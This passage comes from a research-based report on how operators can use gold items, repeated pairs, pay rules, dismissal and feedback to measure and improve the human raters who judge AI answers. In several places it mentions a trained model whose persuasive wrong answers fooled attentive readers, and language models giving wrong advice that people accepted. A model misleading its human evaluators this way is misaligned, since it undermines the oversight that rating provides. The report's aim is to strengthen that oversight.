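Scoring from gold alone is safer in that example, but each gold item replaces an ordinary item that needs a label. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler worked out the best balance in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (2013). When the operator estimates workers' quality from gold alone, the number of gold items per worker should be roughly the square root of the total labels that worker provides, gold included. A worker who provides 100 labels should get about 10 gold items, and one who provides 400 about 20.

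Their basic model concerns quantities such as prices. A worker's answer is the true value, plus a personal bias, plus random noise with variance σ². The operator estimates the bias from k gold items and subtracts it from the worker's other answers. If each ordinary item receives r labels, the average squared error of the final estimates is

(σ²/r) × (1 + 1/k)

Adding gold items reduces the second factor but lowers r, because fewer labels are left for ordinary items. With 100 labels per worker, the exact optimum is 9 gold items. Missing the optimum has a small effect. By the same formula, using 25 gold items raises the error by about 14%, and using 2 raises it by about 25%.

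The rule suits an operator who wants to minimise error in the final answers, but not one deciding whether a particular worker should keep the job. A rater with 400 labels would get only 20 gold items, and a rater who is 60% accurate passes a test of that length a quarter of the time. A rater would have to provide 10,000 labels to get 100 gold items.

The square-root rule was derived for continuous quantities, so it fits a quality score from 0 to 100 better than a choice between two answers. If workers differ in how noisy they are as well as in their bias, the square root is multiplied by a factor, and the best number of gold items for 100 labels rises from 9 to about 15. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, cite the square root as a rule of thumb for estimation tasks and describe an earlier project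 that used one visible gold question for every four questions. They also warn that workers notice and flag gold questions that come from a small pool and keep reappearing.

Liu, Steyvers and Ihler found that an operator needs far fewer gold items when estimating workers' quality and the unknown answers together, as Dawid and Skene did. With very many ordinary items, one gold item per worker can be enough. This holds only if the statistical model is right. When they simulated workers who had biases and analysed the results with a model that assumed none, the joint method needed almost half of all labels to be gold and still did worse than scoring from gold alone.

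They also tested the rule on real estimates. In one dataset, 386 people predicted the point differences in 245 American football games, and the rule prescribed close to the best number of gold items. In the other, 155 students guessed the prices of 80 household products, and the best number was somewhat higher than the rule prescribed. Every student tended to guess too low, so comparing their guesses with one another could not reveal the error, and it took products with known prices to show it. Raters of AI answers may share a similar bias toward confident, polished answers.

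### Showing the same pair twice

Liu and colleagues propose in *How Humans Help LLMs* using repeated items, which need no answer key, to estimate η, the share of pairs that a rater judges attentively instead of by coin flip. When judging attentively, the rater picks answer A with the same probability as the population of careful raters.

Agreement with an expert is a much weaker signal of η when tastes differ. If careful people split 60 to 40 on a pair of answers, and the expert is one of them, an attentive rater agrees with the expert 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 50% for one who guesses at random.

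Liu and colleagues calculated how many items would have to be inspected even with an ideal test, one given the true split on every pair. For three of four preference datasets, the test needed between 100 and 500 items per rater to reduce errors to a reasonable level. The fourth dataset, mostly clear-cut pairs, needed far fewer. For a rater who produces 1,000 judgments a week, a weekly check would mean inspecting several hundred of them, and a company that could pay experts to do that could pay them to do the rating instead. The result is an argument against inspecting ordinary items at random, but a much weaker one against using gold items with a checkable answer, on which attentive people and experts should mostly agree.

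With repeated pairs, the chance that a rater makes the same choice both times is

P(same choice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for attentive people who change their minds. In part of their analysis they set δ at 0.02, so that a fully attentive rater repeats herself 99% of the time, whatever her tastes. Someone who is attentive on 80% of items does so 89% of the time. With 60 repeated pairs, an operator who flags anyone with three or more mismatches would wrongly flag about 2% of fully attentive raters and miss about 4% of the others. In the researchers' simulations, too, repeated items beat the ideal expert test over a wide range of sample sizes, most clearly on the dataset with the vaguest preferences.

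This is practical only when δ is small. The ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their own choices only 68% of the time. If they were fully attentive, δ was 0.64. It would then take nearly 1,900 repeated pairs to distinguish them from people who were attentive on 80% of items while keeping both kinds of error at about 5%.

Other evidence on stability is mixed and depends on the question. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports high consistency among people who rated how similar two AI answers were, even though the repeats came after a long delay and in reversed order. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report less consistency in PRISM, a dataset with ratings on a 100-point scale. When the same person rated near-identical exchanges more than once, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points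 in 20% of cases. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Such an exchange gives raters little to have a preference about, so an erratic score may reflect the item more than the rater's effort.

Removing inconsistent raters can also shift the results in one direction. In a second dataset, about harmful prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest. Dropping the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

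Repeated pairs can even favour a rater who is always fooled. She gets full marks for making the same mistake twice, while a colleague who accepts the 95% answer to the disease question on Monday but does the arithmetic on Thursday is marked inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will also pass any consistency check. Repeats are an easy way to find out who is paying attention, but operators still need items with known answers to find out who gets fooled.

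### What a separate persuasion score would cost

An operator who looks only at the total score on gold items can also miss a rater's consistent errors on one kind of item. Suppose the pass mark is 70% and 4 of 20 gold items contain persuasive wrong answers. A rater who falls for all four but gets everything else right scores 80% and passes. If she is right on 95% of the other items, she still passes 96% of the time, compared with 91% for someone who is right 80% of the time on every kind of item.

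Reporting the four items separately is of limited help. If a rater gets two of them right, the 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 7% to 93%, so she could be fooled nearly always or hardly ever. Scoring individual airport screeners on a handful of planted threats is difficult for a similar reason.

| Persuasive items | Right | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7% to 93% |
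| 20 | 10 | 27% to 73% |
| 50 | 25 | 36% to 64% |
| 100 | 50 | 40% to 60% |

A posterior estimate makes the problem harder to see but doesn't remove it. In the first set-up of Wen's experiment, readers caught about 35% of the trained model's wrong answers. If an operator starts from that figure and gives it the weight of ten earlier items, a rater who gets two out of four right has an estimated score of 39%. That looks reasonable, but it mostly reflects other people's results.

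The number of gold items needed depends on the difference between raters that the operator wants to detect. It takes roughly 40 items with persuasive wrong answers to distinguish a rater who catches 35% of them from one who catches 60%, with about a 5% chance of error either way. Another 40 items with persuasive right answers would show whether the better rater can tell right from wrong or is just suspicious of good writing. At the three minutes per question that Wen's readers used, the 80 items take four hours.

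Gold items that pair a persuasive wrong answer with a plain right one take longer to collect when they are spread through a normal queue. They make up a quarter of the gold items in the balanced set proposed earlier, so a rater must label 160 gold items to complete 40 of these pairs. If one item in ten is gold, she has to work through 1,600 items before the operator can score her. For a rater with 1,600 labels, the square-root rule would suggest 40 gold items, and only ten of them would be of this kind.

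Measuring one rater's improvement takes even more gold items. In the first section's example, training raised d′ from 0.59 to about 1.2. If the rater judges 100 persuasive right answers and 100 persuasive wrong ones before training, and as many again afterwards, the standard error of the change is about 0.27, so an improvement of about 0.6 would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. She would have to make 400 judgments in all, on items she hasn't seen before.

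Measuring a group's average takes far fewer items per rater than measuring an individual. If 100 raters each judge four persuasive items, the 400 judgments give an average with a standard error between 2.5 and 5 percentage points, depending on how much the raters differ from one another. The items should vary from rater to rater, since otherwise the average describes only those four arguments. An operator can use this method to find out whether a training course made the group harder to fool, but four items per person are far too few for deciding whom to dismiss.

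## Do pay and dismissal tied to gold items improve ratings?

Paying raters for correct answers on gold items mostly makes them try harder, and dismissing low scorers mostly changes who does the rating. Both can raise the average quality of a set of labels, but neither helps much when a rater reads carefully and still believes a persuasive wrong answer.

### Paying for effort that nobody can see

A company that buys ratings can't see how carefully a rater reads. Economists call this a principal-agent problem: the principal (the company) pays, and the agent (the rater) decides how hard to work. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues apply the standard model to preference raters, using these quantities:

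- η, as before the share of items she judges attentively, which the company can't observe
- w, her pay, and G(w), what that pay is worth to her
- E(η), what the effort costs her, which climbs faster as η rises
- μ(η), what ratings of that quality are worth to the company

The rater wants to maximize G(w) − E(η), and the company wants to maximize μ(η) − w. The rater turns the job down if it leaves her worse off than her next-best option, which is worth U₀.

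If the company could see η, it would choose the most profitable level, η*, and pay the rater a fixed sum w* just large enough to keep her, so that G(w*) = E(η*) + U₀. This is the first-best outcome. In practice, the company inspects n items and pays according to what it finds, and the rater chooses whatever η suits her under that contract. The second-best outcome is the most profitable one the company can reach this way. The difference in profit between the two outcomes is what the company loses because effort is hidden.

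Much of that loss comes from compensating raters for the effect of luck on their pay. A rater who is right 80% of the time has about a 91% chance of passing a test that requires at least 14 correct answers out of 20. Suppose passing adds $12 to a base wage of $4, so that she earns $14.92 on average. If her satisfaction grows with the square root of her pay, she would be just as happy with a fixed $14.59, so the company spends 33 cents to make up for the uncertainty.

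Inspecting more items reduces the uncertainty. Liu and colleagues proved that when n items are inspected, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a pass-or-fail bonus and to 1/n when pay is proportional to measured quality. No other contract can improve on the 1/n rate.

| Items inspected | Pass-or-fail bonus, 1/√(n log n) | Proportional pay, 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.047 | 0.010 |

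These figures leave out the constants, so they can't show which scheme is better at 10 items. They do show that going from 10 items to 100 cuts the gap by a factor of about 4.5 under the bonus and 10 under proportional pay.

The bonus improves more slowly because the rater adapts to it. Once a careful rater is almost sure of her bonus, she can relax a little and still expect to pass, so she ends up just above the pass mark, where bad luck can still make her fail. If her effort never changed, a longer test would make an undeserved failure exponentially less likely. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* extends the result for bonuses to a wider range of quality scores.

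A pass mark also gives the strongest incentive to improve to raters whose accuracy is already near it. On the same 20-item test, a rater who improves from 65% to 70% accuracy raises her chance of passing by 19 percentage points, compared with 7 points for going from 50% to 55% and 2 points for going from 85% to 90%. Proportional pay rewards all three improvements equally.

The theory depends on raters disliking risk. If a rater cares only about average pay, the right proportional contract closes the gap completely, even if the company inspects only one item.

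### Paying for honest confidence

A worker who earns money for each right answer and loses nothing for a wrong one should always guess. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) proposed an "I'm not sure" option and a payment rule that makes it worth using. The operator chooses a confidence threshold T, below which it would rather the worker skip the question. A right answer on a gold item multiplies the worker's bonus by 1/T, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. The bonus starts at T^G times the maximum, where G is the number of gold items.

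In their example, T is 1/2, there are three gold items and the maximum bonus is 80 cents. The bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles with each right answer. For a choice between two AI answers, T has to be above 1/2, because a rater is always at least 50% sure of the option she thinks more likely. With T at 0.75, the bonus starts at 33.75 cents and rises with each right answer, to 45, 60 and then 80 cents.

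Suppose a rater has two gold items right and is 60% sure about the third. If she skips it, she keeps 60 cents. If she answers, she has a 60% chance of 80 cents and a 40% chance of nothing, which averages 48 cents, 12 cents less than skipping. If she is 90% sure, answering is worth 72 cents on average, so she should answer. She doesn't know which items are gold, so the same reasoning applies to every item in the queue.

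The general proof repeats this step for each gold item. Answering an item with confidence p multiplies her expected bonus by p/T, so answering lowers the expected bonus when p is below T. Shah and Zhou also proved that no other rule gives workers this incentive while paying the minimum to someone whose attempted gold answers are all wrong. A person clicking at random on the three items would average 10 cents, compared with 40 cents under a rule that adds a fixed reward for each right answer.

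A longer version of the rule scores stated confidence. An operator might offer "fairly sure" for confidence between 60% and 80%, and "certain" for anything higher. One set of multipliers that fits Shah and Zhou's formulas is 1.4 for "fairly sure" and right, 0.4 for "fairly sure" and wrong, 1.5 for "certain" and right, and 0 for "certain" and wrong. A rater can then expect these multipliers on average:

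| Her real confidence | Skip | "Fairly sure" | "Certain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | **1.00** | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 1.00 | **1.10** | 1.05 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.30 | **1.35** |

The honest report pays best in each row. But the rule only encourages raters to report their confidence honestly, even when that confidence is misplaced. According to this table, a rater who is 90% sure because a persuasive wrong answer misled her should say that she is certain.

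Shah and Zhou tested both versions on Amazon Mechanical Turk with nine tasks, including image labelling and speech transcription. Thirty-five workers did each task under each of three pay schemes. Workers who could skip questions made far fewer errors on those they answered than workers who had to answer everything for a fixed reward per right answer. On the multiple-choice tasks, majority votes under the skip scheme were also usually more accurate, often with half the errors or fewer. The total cost was similar or lower. But the groups differed in both the skip option and the payment rule, so the option may have helped more than the rule. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary and doubt that workers fully understood the rules in so short a time.

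The rule is also harsh on good workers. A rater who answers all ten gold items and is right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of losing her whole bonus. Raters who dislike risk would probably want higher base pay to accept that.

### A trial with preference raters

The small trial in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* also tied a bonus to its gold items. Ninety raters, recruited through Prolific, a site that supplies paid research participants, judged which answer in each of nine pairs was safer. Everyone was told in the task description that getting both gold items right would earn a bonus worth half the base payment.

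Half of the raters saw two gold pairs that looked like ordinary items, and the other half saw the same two pairs turned into instructed checks. The researchers then measured accuracy on the other seven pairs, which they had also chosen because their answers were fairly clear.

| Type of gold item | Accuracy of those who got both right | Accuracy of those who missed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
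| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed check | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Raters who passed the gold items did better on the rest, so even two gold items helped to separate careful raters from careless ones. Gold items that looked like ordinary ones seemed to do this better than instructed checks, but the advantage was only 4.1 points, or less than a third of one item per rater. Even if half of each group had passed, the standard error of such a difference would be about 5.5 points, so the advantage could be due to chance.

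The paper suggests that ordinary-looking gold had a stronger influence on how raters behaved, but the trial can't show this because everyone had gold items and could earn the bonus. A careful rater would pass the gold items and do well on the other pairs with or without the bonus. To test whether the bonus improved accuracy, the researchers would have needed to offer it to a random half of the raters. The paper also mentions a 2011 study by Harris in which positive incentives based on gold questions improved accuracy, but the tasks were in human resources.

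### When more effort doesn't help

Missing a gold item can be a sign of careful reading when the wrong answer is persuasive, although the principal-agent model treats it as a sign of low effort. The attentive readers in Wen's first set-up caught only about 35% of the trained model's wrong answers, while random guessing would have caught 50%. A bonus based only on such items would therefore pay raters more for guessing than for reading the answers.

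Mixing in ordinary gold items gives raters a reason to read again, but a bonus can still make them less accurate on persuasive items. Suppose a rater is right on 95% of ordinary items and 35% of persuasive ones when she reads attentively, and on half of either kind when she doesn't. If a bonus gets her to read every item attentively instead of 80% of them, her accuracy rises from 86% to 95% on ordinary items but falls from 38% to 35% on persuasive ones.

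This example assumes that more effort means more of the same kind of reading. Money could also encourage a rater to work out the probability herself or look up the source. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a formula for when someone will do that instead of accepting an AI's suggestion. A person who knows the odds accepts the suggestion if

P(AI right) ≥ P(she would be right alone) − λ/(γ + β)

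where λ is the cost of the effort, γ the reward for a right answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose she would be right 70% of the time alone, the AI is right 60% of the time, and the effort is worth 2 cents to her. If 10 cents separate the reward from the penalty, the right-hand side is 50%, and she follows the AI even though she would do better herself. If the stake is 40 cents, the right-hand side is 65%, and she does the work.

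But if a persuasive argument has convinced her that the AI is 90% likely to be right, no stake will make her check, because the right-hand side can approach 70% but never exceed it. Higher pay therefore helps only with people who suspect an answer is wrong but can't be bothered to check it.

Experiments on wrong AI advice fit this fairly well, though they only partly resemble rating because participants answered questions with an AI's help instead of judging finished answers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports an experiment with 114 people in which a larger bonus made participants less likely to follow an AI when it was wrong.

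In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and gave some of them language-model advice that was almost always wrong. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing for saying they didn't know. In the last of five experiments, with 853 people, the advice appeared automatically, much as an AI answer appears to a rater.

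| Condition | Right answers | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| No advice, no money at stake | 27% | 35% |
| No advice, money at stake | 27% | 39% |
| Wrong advice, no money at stake | 7% | 1% |
| Wrong advice, money at stake | 14% | 7% |

With money at stake, people who saw the wrong advice were right twice as often as when no money was at stake, but still about half as often as people who saw no advice. By these averages, they lost about 6.5 cents per question, though they could have avoided any loss by declining every question. An earlier experiment in the series let people choose whether to request advice and asked how confident they were. With money at stake, people who could get advice rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average and were right 17% of the time.

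Film trivia is a hard case for incentives, because someone who doesn't remember the colour of a turtle in a film can't work it out by thinking harder. Shaw and Nave instead gave people puzzles they could reason through, with help from an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each response was right. This group rejected 42% of the faulty advice, while the other participants rejected 20%. That is a large improvement, but the group still accepted most of the faulty advice, and it still lowered their accuracy. Because the same people received both the bonus and the feedback, the effects of the two can't be separated.

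Paying people extra to solve items themselves is riskier. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people identify distorted images with help from an AI. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer, however they reached it. A second group earned 3 pence, plus another 3 if they had chosen to solve the item themselves. A third group earned 3 pence, plus another 6 if they had solved the item themselves when the AI had low confidence.

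| Pay scheme | Followed the AI without trying | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where people usually beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| Bonus on every item | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| Bonus where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

The bonus on every item greatly reduced reliance on the AI but slightly reduced accuracy. To earn the bonus, many people chose to solve an item themselves and then entered the AI's answer anyway. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by more than 7 points on the items where human judgment was most useful, though people completed fewer items and found the work more demanding.

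The targeted version would be hard to copy with preference raters. Persuasive wrong answers usually sound confident, but on ordinary items the operator doesn't know which confident answers are wrong. A bonus for rejecting polished answers would, like the second scheme, reward raters for appearing independent. A bonus for correct choices on a balanced gold set at least gives them no reason to reject good answers.

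### Dismissing raters

Dismissal can raise the average quality of ratings even if no rater improves. In the earlier pool of 1,000 raters, the 20-item test with a 70% pass mark raises average accuracy from 78% to 79.4%, but it removes 153 raters, half of whom were good.

The threat of dismissal may also make the remaining raters work harder, but only if more effort would let them pass. Jin and colleagues distinguish a worker's motivation from her expertise, and a gold score reflects both. One rater might read every item and get 65% right because the subject is difficult for her. Another would get 95% right if he read everything, but he reads a third of the items, guesses the rest, and also scores 65%. A warning might raise his score to 95%, but she is already doing her best and will still fail the 20-item test more often than not.

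*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* quotes a Reddit user who had earned almost $2,000 on the rating platform Outlier and was annoyed by people who cheat, lose their place and then complain about not being paid. Some of those complaints may come from honest raters like the woman in this example. If the platform also discards her earlier work, it loses labels that were right about two times in three, so it would waste less by keeping them at a lower weight.

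An operator can use easy gold items alongside difficult ones to partly distinguish a rater who guesses from one who struggles with the subject. The guesser will miss easy items too, while the struggling rater should get nearly all of them right. The struggling rater may need easier material or training, because the threat of dismissal will not teach them the subject.

The fairness problem is worst with persuasive gold items, because careful people often miss them. If readers as good as those in Wen's experiment had to catch 14 of 20 persuasive wrong answers to keep their jobs, almost all of them would be dismissed. Someone who flipped a coin for each answer would be more likely to pass, with about a 6% chance. Basing the pass mark on how attentive raters score would avoid these dismissals, but it would also keep raters who are often fooled.

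Pay and dismissal also lose their effect if raters can recognise the gold items, because their scores on those items then no longer show how well they do the rest of their work. Raters are more likely to recognise the items when the set is small or the operator reuses it.

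## Does showing raters the right answer make them better at the task?

Workers who see the right answer after a gold item usually do somewhat better on similar items, at least while the feedback continues. There is much less evidence that they get better at spotting kinds of errors they haven't been shown.

Seeing the right answer can raise a rater's score in three ways. A rater may have misread the guidelines and think a missing detail is worse than an invented one. A single correction may fix many of her later judgments, although she notices no more errors than before. Another rater may know the rules but skim, and he reads more carefully when a visible gold item reminds him that someone is checking. A third may learn to notice a problem she used to miss, such as a medical risk given without the number of people it applies to.

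Knowledge of the guidelines should last after feedback stops, while extra attention will probably fade. A better ability to spot errors should also last, and at best it should extend to errors unlike those in training. Determining which of these explains an improvement requires knowing whether the test items were new, whether they were the same kind as the training items, and whether feedback had stopped.

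### Learning the answer mix

Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, found that workers also learn which answer is usually correct. Their workers judged whether products in an online shop's search results matched the query. An iPhone case, for example, counted as "Not Matching" for the query "iphone". Of 255 people who came to the task, 116 passed an entry round of 20 items with feedback. They then saw five visible gold items for every 20 ordinary ones, and the software blocked anyone whose accuracy was poor.

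The right label was "Not Matching" for about 83% of the test items. Le and colleagues randomly split the workers into five groups and varied how often "Not Matching" was the right label in each group's gold items.

| Gold items labelled "Not Matching" | Average worker accuracy | "Not Matching" items that workers labelled correctly | Share of workers' "Not Matching" labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
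| 8% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 90.9% |
| 23% | 70.8% | 71.4% | 89.5% |
| 47% | 74.9% | 77.4% | 93.0% |
| 56% | 76.3% | 80.0% | 91.7% |
| 84% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 91.5% |

Accuracy rose as the gold mix approached the test mix, but that doesn't show that workers became more skilled. Someone who answered "Not Matching" every time would have scored 83%, more than the average worker in any group. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that workers in the 84% group wrongly gave that label to about 37% of the other items, compared with 28% in the 47% group. Discrimination (d′) is about 1.3 in both groups, so the extra accuracy came from response bias. When Le and colleagues combined the labels by majority vote, the 47% group did best, with 87.7% accuracy compared with 85% for the 84% group. However, the groups were small, with 17 to 37 workers each after the entry round.

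The test items were new but of the same kind as the gold items. Every group received feedback throughout, so the experiment can't show whether feedback helped at all. But it supports the earlier warning that preference raters would learn to choose the plainer answer if that answer were correct in most of their visible gold items.

### Feedback that keeps workers careful

Hettiachchi and colleagues did include a group without feedback. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to draw a box around every face in a photograph. The 140 photographs each had between 1 and 14 faces. They scored each face by dividing the area where the worker's box and the correct box overlapped by the total area the two boxes covered, and a missed face scored zero. A photograph's score is the average across all its faces. For example, a worker who finds 12 of 14 faces and averages 85% on those 12 scores 73% for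 the photograph.

Without special measures, the average score was 73.7, and it fell as the number of faces rose. Hettiachchi and colleagues then tried several standard ways to improve quality.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No special measures | 73.7 |
| Pay in proportion to the number of faces | 69.1 |
| Low base pay, with a bonus afterwards for each correct box | 59.5 |
| Splitting photographs into jobs of up to three faces, marked by other workers | 71.7 |
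| The same, with faces marked from the answer key | 67.5 |
| Having workers add to and correct one another's boxes | 55.6 |
| One visible gold item for every four ordinary ones | 75.5 |

Only gold items whose answers were shown to workers raised the score. After each gold photograph, workers saw the correct boxes next to their own, how much the boxes overlapped for each face, and how many faces they had missed.

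The researchers next varied when workers saw the gold items. Giving them all at the start produced the same average as spreading them out, 75.5. But quality declined during the job when the gold items came only at the start, as it did with no gold items, and held steady when they were spread out. This suggests that the gold items helped by keeping workers attentive, because workers who had learned to draw a good box from the opening items would still have known how to do it later.

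The final design reached 79.3, a gain of 5.6 points, or about 7% of the original score. Workers saw gold items often at first, then about once in every 20 items. Anyone who failed a gold item got another straight away, and workers who failed three in a row and had a low average had to stop. A banner showed each worker's running accuracy and pay tier. Most of the improvement came on photographs with many faces, where workers may be tempted to stop early, and the researchers suggest that the banner made the consequences of a few careless photographs clearer. Because they added all these features together, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the banner and how much from removing weak workers. The extra attention didn't slow workers down, as they averaged 168 seconds per photograph, compared with 183 without gold.

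The ordinary photographs were again of the same kind as the gold ones, and feedback continued throughout in every version except the one that used gold photographs only at the start. A missed face is also obvious once someone points it out, whereas a rater who learns that she chose a persuasive wrong answer may still not see what was wrong with it.

### What remains when feedback stops

Oleson and colleagues, who introduced programmatic gold in 2011, also proposed using gold items to train workers. But they were mainly interested in quality assurance and did not focus on measuring how much workers learned, as Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues point out in *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2016). Doroudi and colleagues measured this on questions that took several web searches to answer. Nearly 1,900 people began the job. Those in the training groups first did two training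 tasks, and everyone who stayed then got up to five new questions without being shown the answers.

| Training | Accuracy on new questions | Minutes per new question | Share of starters who finished at least one new question | Average training pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 8.3 | 53% | $0 |
| Solving two more questions | 54% | 6.7 | 25% | $2.43 |
| Solving two questions, then seeing an expert's solution to each | 51% | 6.7 | 26% | $2.44 |
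| Reading two expert solutions | 61% | 9.6 | 52% | $0.20 |
| Checking two other workers' solutions | 55% | 9.5 | 44% | $1.00 |

The visible-gold group, which solved questions and then saw expert solutions, gained only 3 points over no training, too little to distinguish from chance. People who just read the same expert solutions gained 13 points. In the visible-gold group, half of the people who might have reached the new questions had already left, so part of the difference between the groups may be due to who stayed.

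Visible gold did help workers avoid one kind of mistake. Many questions required several steps, and workers often gave the answer to an earlier step as their final answer. On one such question, 84% of workers who had received gold were right, compared with 67% of untrained workers. But on a question with no obvious intermediate answer, only 26% of those who had received gold were right, compared with 43% of untrained workers. Doroudi and colleagues suggest that workers who saw the correct solution after their own attempt looked only for what they had done wrong and didn't study the expert's method. Those who had got the training questions right may also have concluded that they could relax. The researchers offered these explanations after seeing the results, and each comparison uses a single question.

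If raters react the same way, a rater who falls for an invented statistic on a gold item may learn to check statistics, while one who chooses correctly by chance will conclude that her habits are good enough. Doroudi and colleagues propose asking people how the expert's approach differed from their own, which would make both raters look at the whole solution.

The expert solutions may have worked partly by showing people what the task required. On a five-point scale, people who read them rated the training 4.08 for helping them understand the task and 3.25 for improving their general search ability. They also spent more time on each new question. Better understanding of the instructions and more effort could explain much of the 13-point gain, although the gain persisted on new and quite different questions after the training ended.

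Checking other people's work is the training closest to rating. In a second experiment, workers who checked one short solution and then one long one did as well as those who read expert solutions (both 59%). A subgroup of 34 people who checked a medium-length solution and then a very long one reached 69%, but the researchers picked them out afterwards. In the first experiment, whether the checked solution was right or wrong made no clear difference. Longer solutions seemed to help more, perhaps because they laid out more of the steps. Training with long solutions risks teaching preference raters to value length, and they already tend to favour longer answers.

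### Expert feedback and the people who survive it

The gains from a much longer course are larger but harder to interpret. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned workers to four ways of writing multiple-choice questions about a passage. One group only wrote questions, and another also explained each one. The other two took a tutorial with quizzes and then wrote questions in three practice rounds, with feedback after each. Experts wrote all the feedback for one of these groups. For the other, experts wrote the first round of feedback and promoted workers wrote the rest.

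The aim was to get questions that people could answer but language models couldn't. On questions whose answer every annotator agreed on, human accuracy exceeded that of two models by these margins:

| How workers wrote the questions | Lead over RoBERTa | Lead over UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Writing only | 7.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Writing with explanations | 5.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Feedback mostly from other workers | 9.7 points | 1.4 points |
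| Feedback from experts | 13.9 points | 6.7 points |

Writing explanations had no effect by itself. About 48% of a sample were copies or near-copies of other explanations, and nearly all of those were empty remarks such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question". NVIDIA and Meta also collect written reasons from preference raters, but this may do little to make raters more careful if nobody reads the reasons.

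Feedback from other workers was less useful than feedback from experts, probably because it was less consistent. The experts' grades agreed moderately (0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the workers' grades agreed much less (0.33). An operator who sets the answers for visible gold by majority vote among ordinary raters could have the same problem.

Workers wrote the final questions after the practice rounds, using new passages. But only 20% of the 150 people who completed the tutorial reached the final round, because the researchers dismissed the weakest after each stage. They didn't select the untrained group this way. The experts may have taught people to write harder questions, or just identified those who already could. To tell which, Nangia and colleagues would have needed another group that they graded and selected in the same way but gave no feedback. The tutorial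 also explained what counted as a good question, so any real learning was partly about the guidelines. And writing a tricky wrong option is a different skill from noticing one, though practice at writing them may help people notice them.

### Learning to recognise machine-written text

Telling human from machine writing is closer to the rater's job, because in both tasks people judge finished text and fluent style can mislead them. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, had 1,170 people each judge five stories, news articles or recipes after a short training. Some of the texts came from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Untrained people were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

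Written advice on what to look for raised raters' accuracy to 52%. Three practice texts, each followed by the right answer and an explanation, raised it to 55%, and practice on pairs of texts raised it to 53%. Only the 55% result was clearly better than no training, and that gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. Raters were tested without feedback, on new texts of the same kind as the practice texts.

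The three practice texts changed what people looked at but did little to help them judge it. In samples of their written reasons, the share about content rose from 25% to 50%, and the share about form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47% to 33%. People also caught more of the machine-written texts, about 50% instead of 36%. If half of the texts were machine-written, that should have raised overall accuracy by about 7 points, but it rose by only 5 or 6, so people probably also mistook a few more human texts for machine writing.

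Learning the right answer after each judgment helped people recognize AI-written text in an experiment by Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*. The study showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was human. Everyone judged 17 pairs, not counting attention checks. Half of the participants, chosen at random, learned the right answer after each pair, without any explanation. They averaged 65.1% correct, compared with 55.4% for the others. Their odds of being right rose by a factor of about 1.7 over ten pairs, while the other group did not improve.

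Attention alone doesn't explain this result well. Milička and colleagues excluded people who failed the attention checks from both groups, and some participants without feedback were consistently wrong, as if they were carefully applying a false rule. One such rule was that the text that was easier to read must be the human one. Without feedback, people's odds of being right were about eight times as high when that rule gave the correct answer as when it didn't. With feedback, the odds were still more than three times as high, so people relied on the rule less but hadn't given it up. Feedback also brought their confidence closer to their accuracy.

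This is the best evidence here that being told the right answer can improve discrimination, and the rule that feedback weakened resembles a rater's preference for polished answers. But people may have learned the habits of a single model. All the machine passages came from one version of GPT-4o with one set of instructions, and the feedback continued to the last pair. A rater who gets visible gold written by one language model could learn to recognise that model's wrong answers and still accept another's.

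### Studies of people who judge model answers

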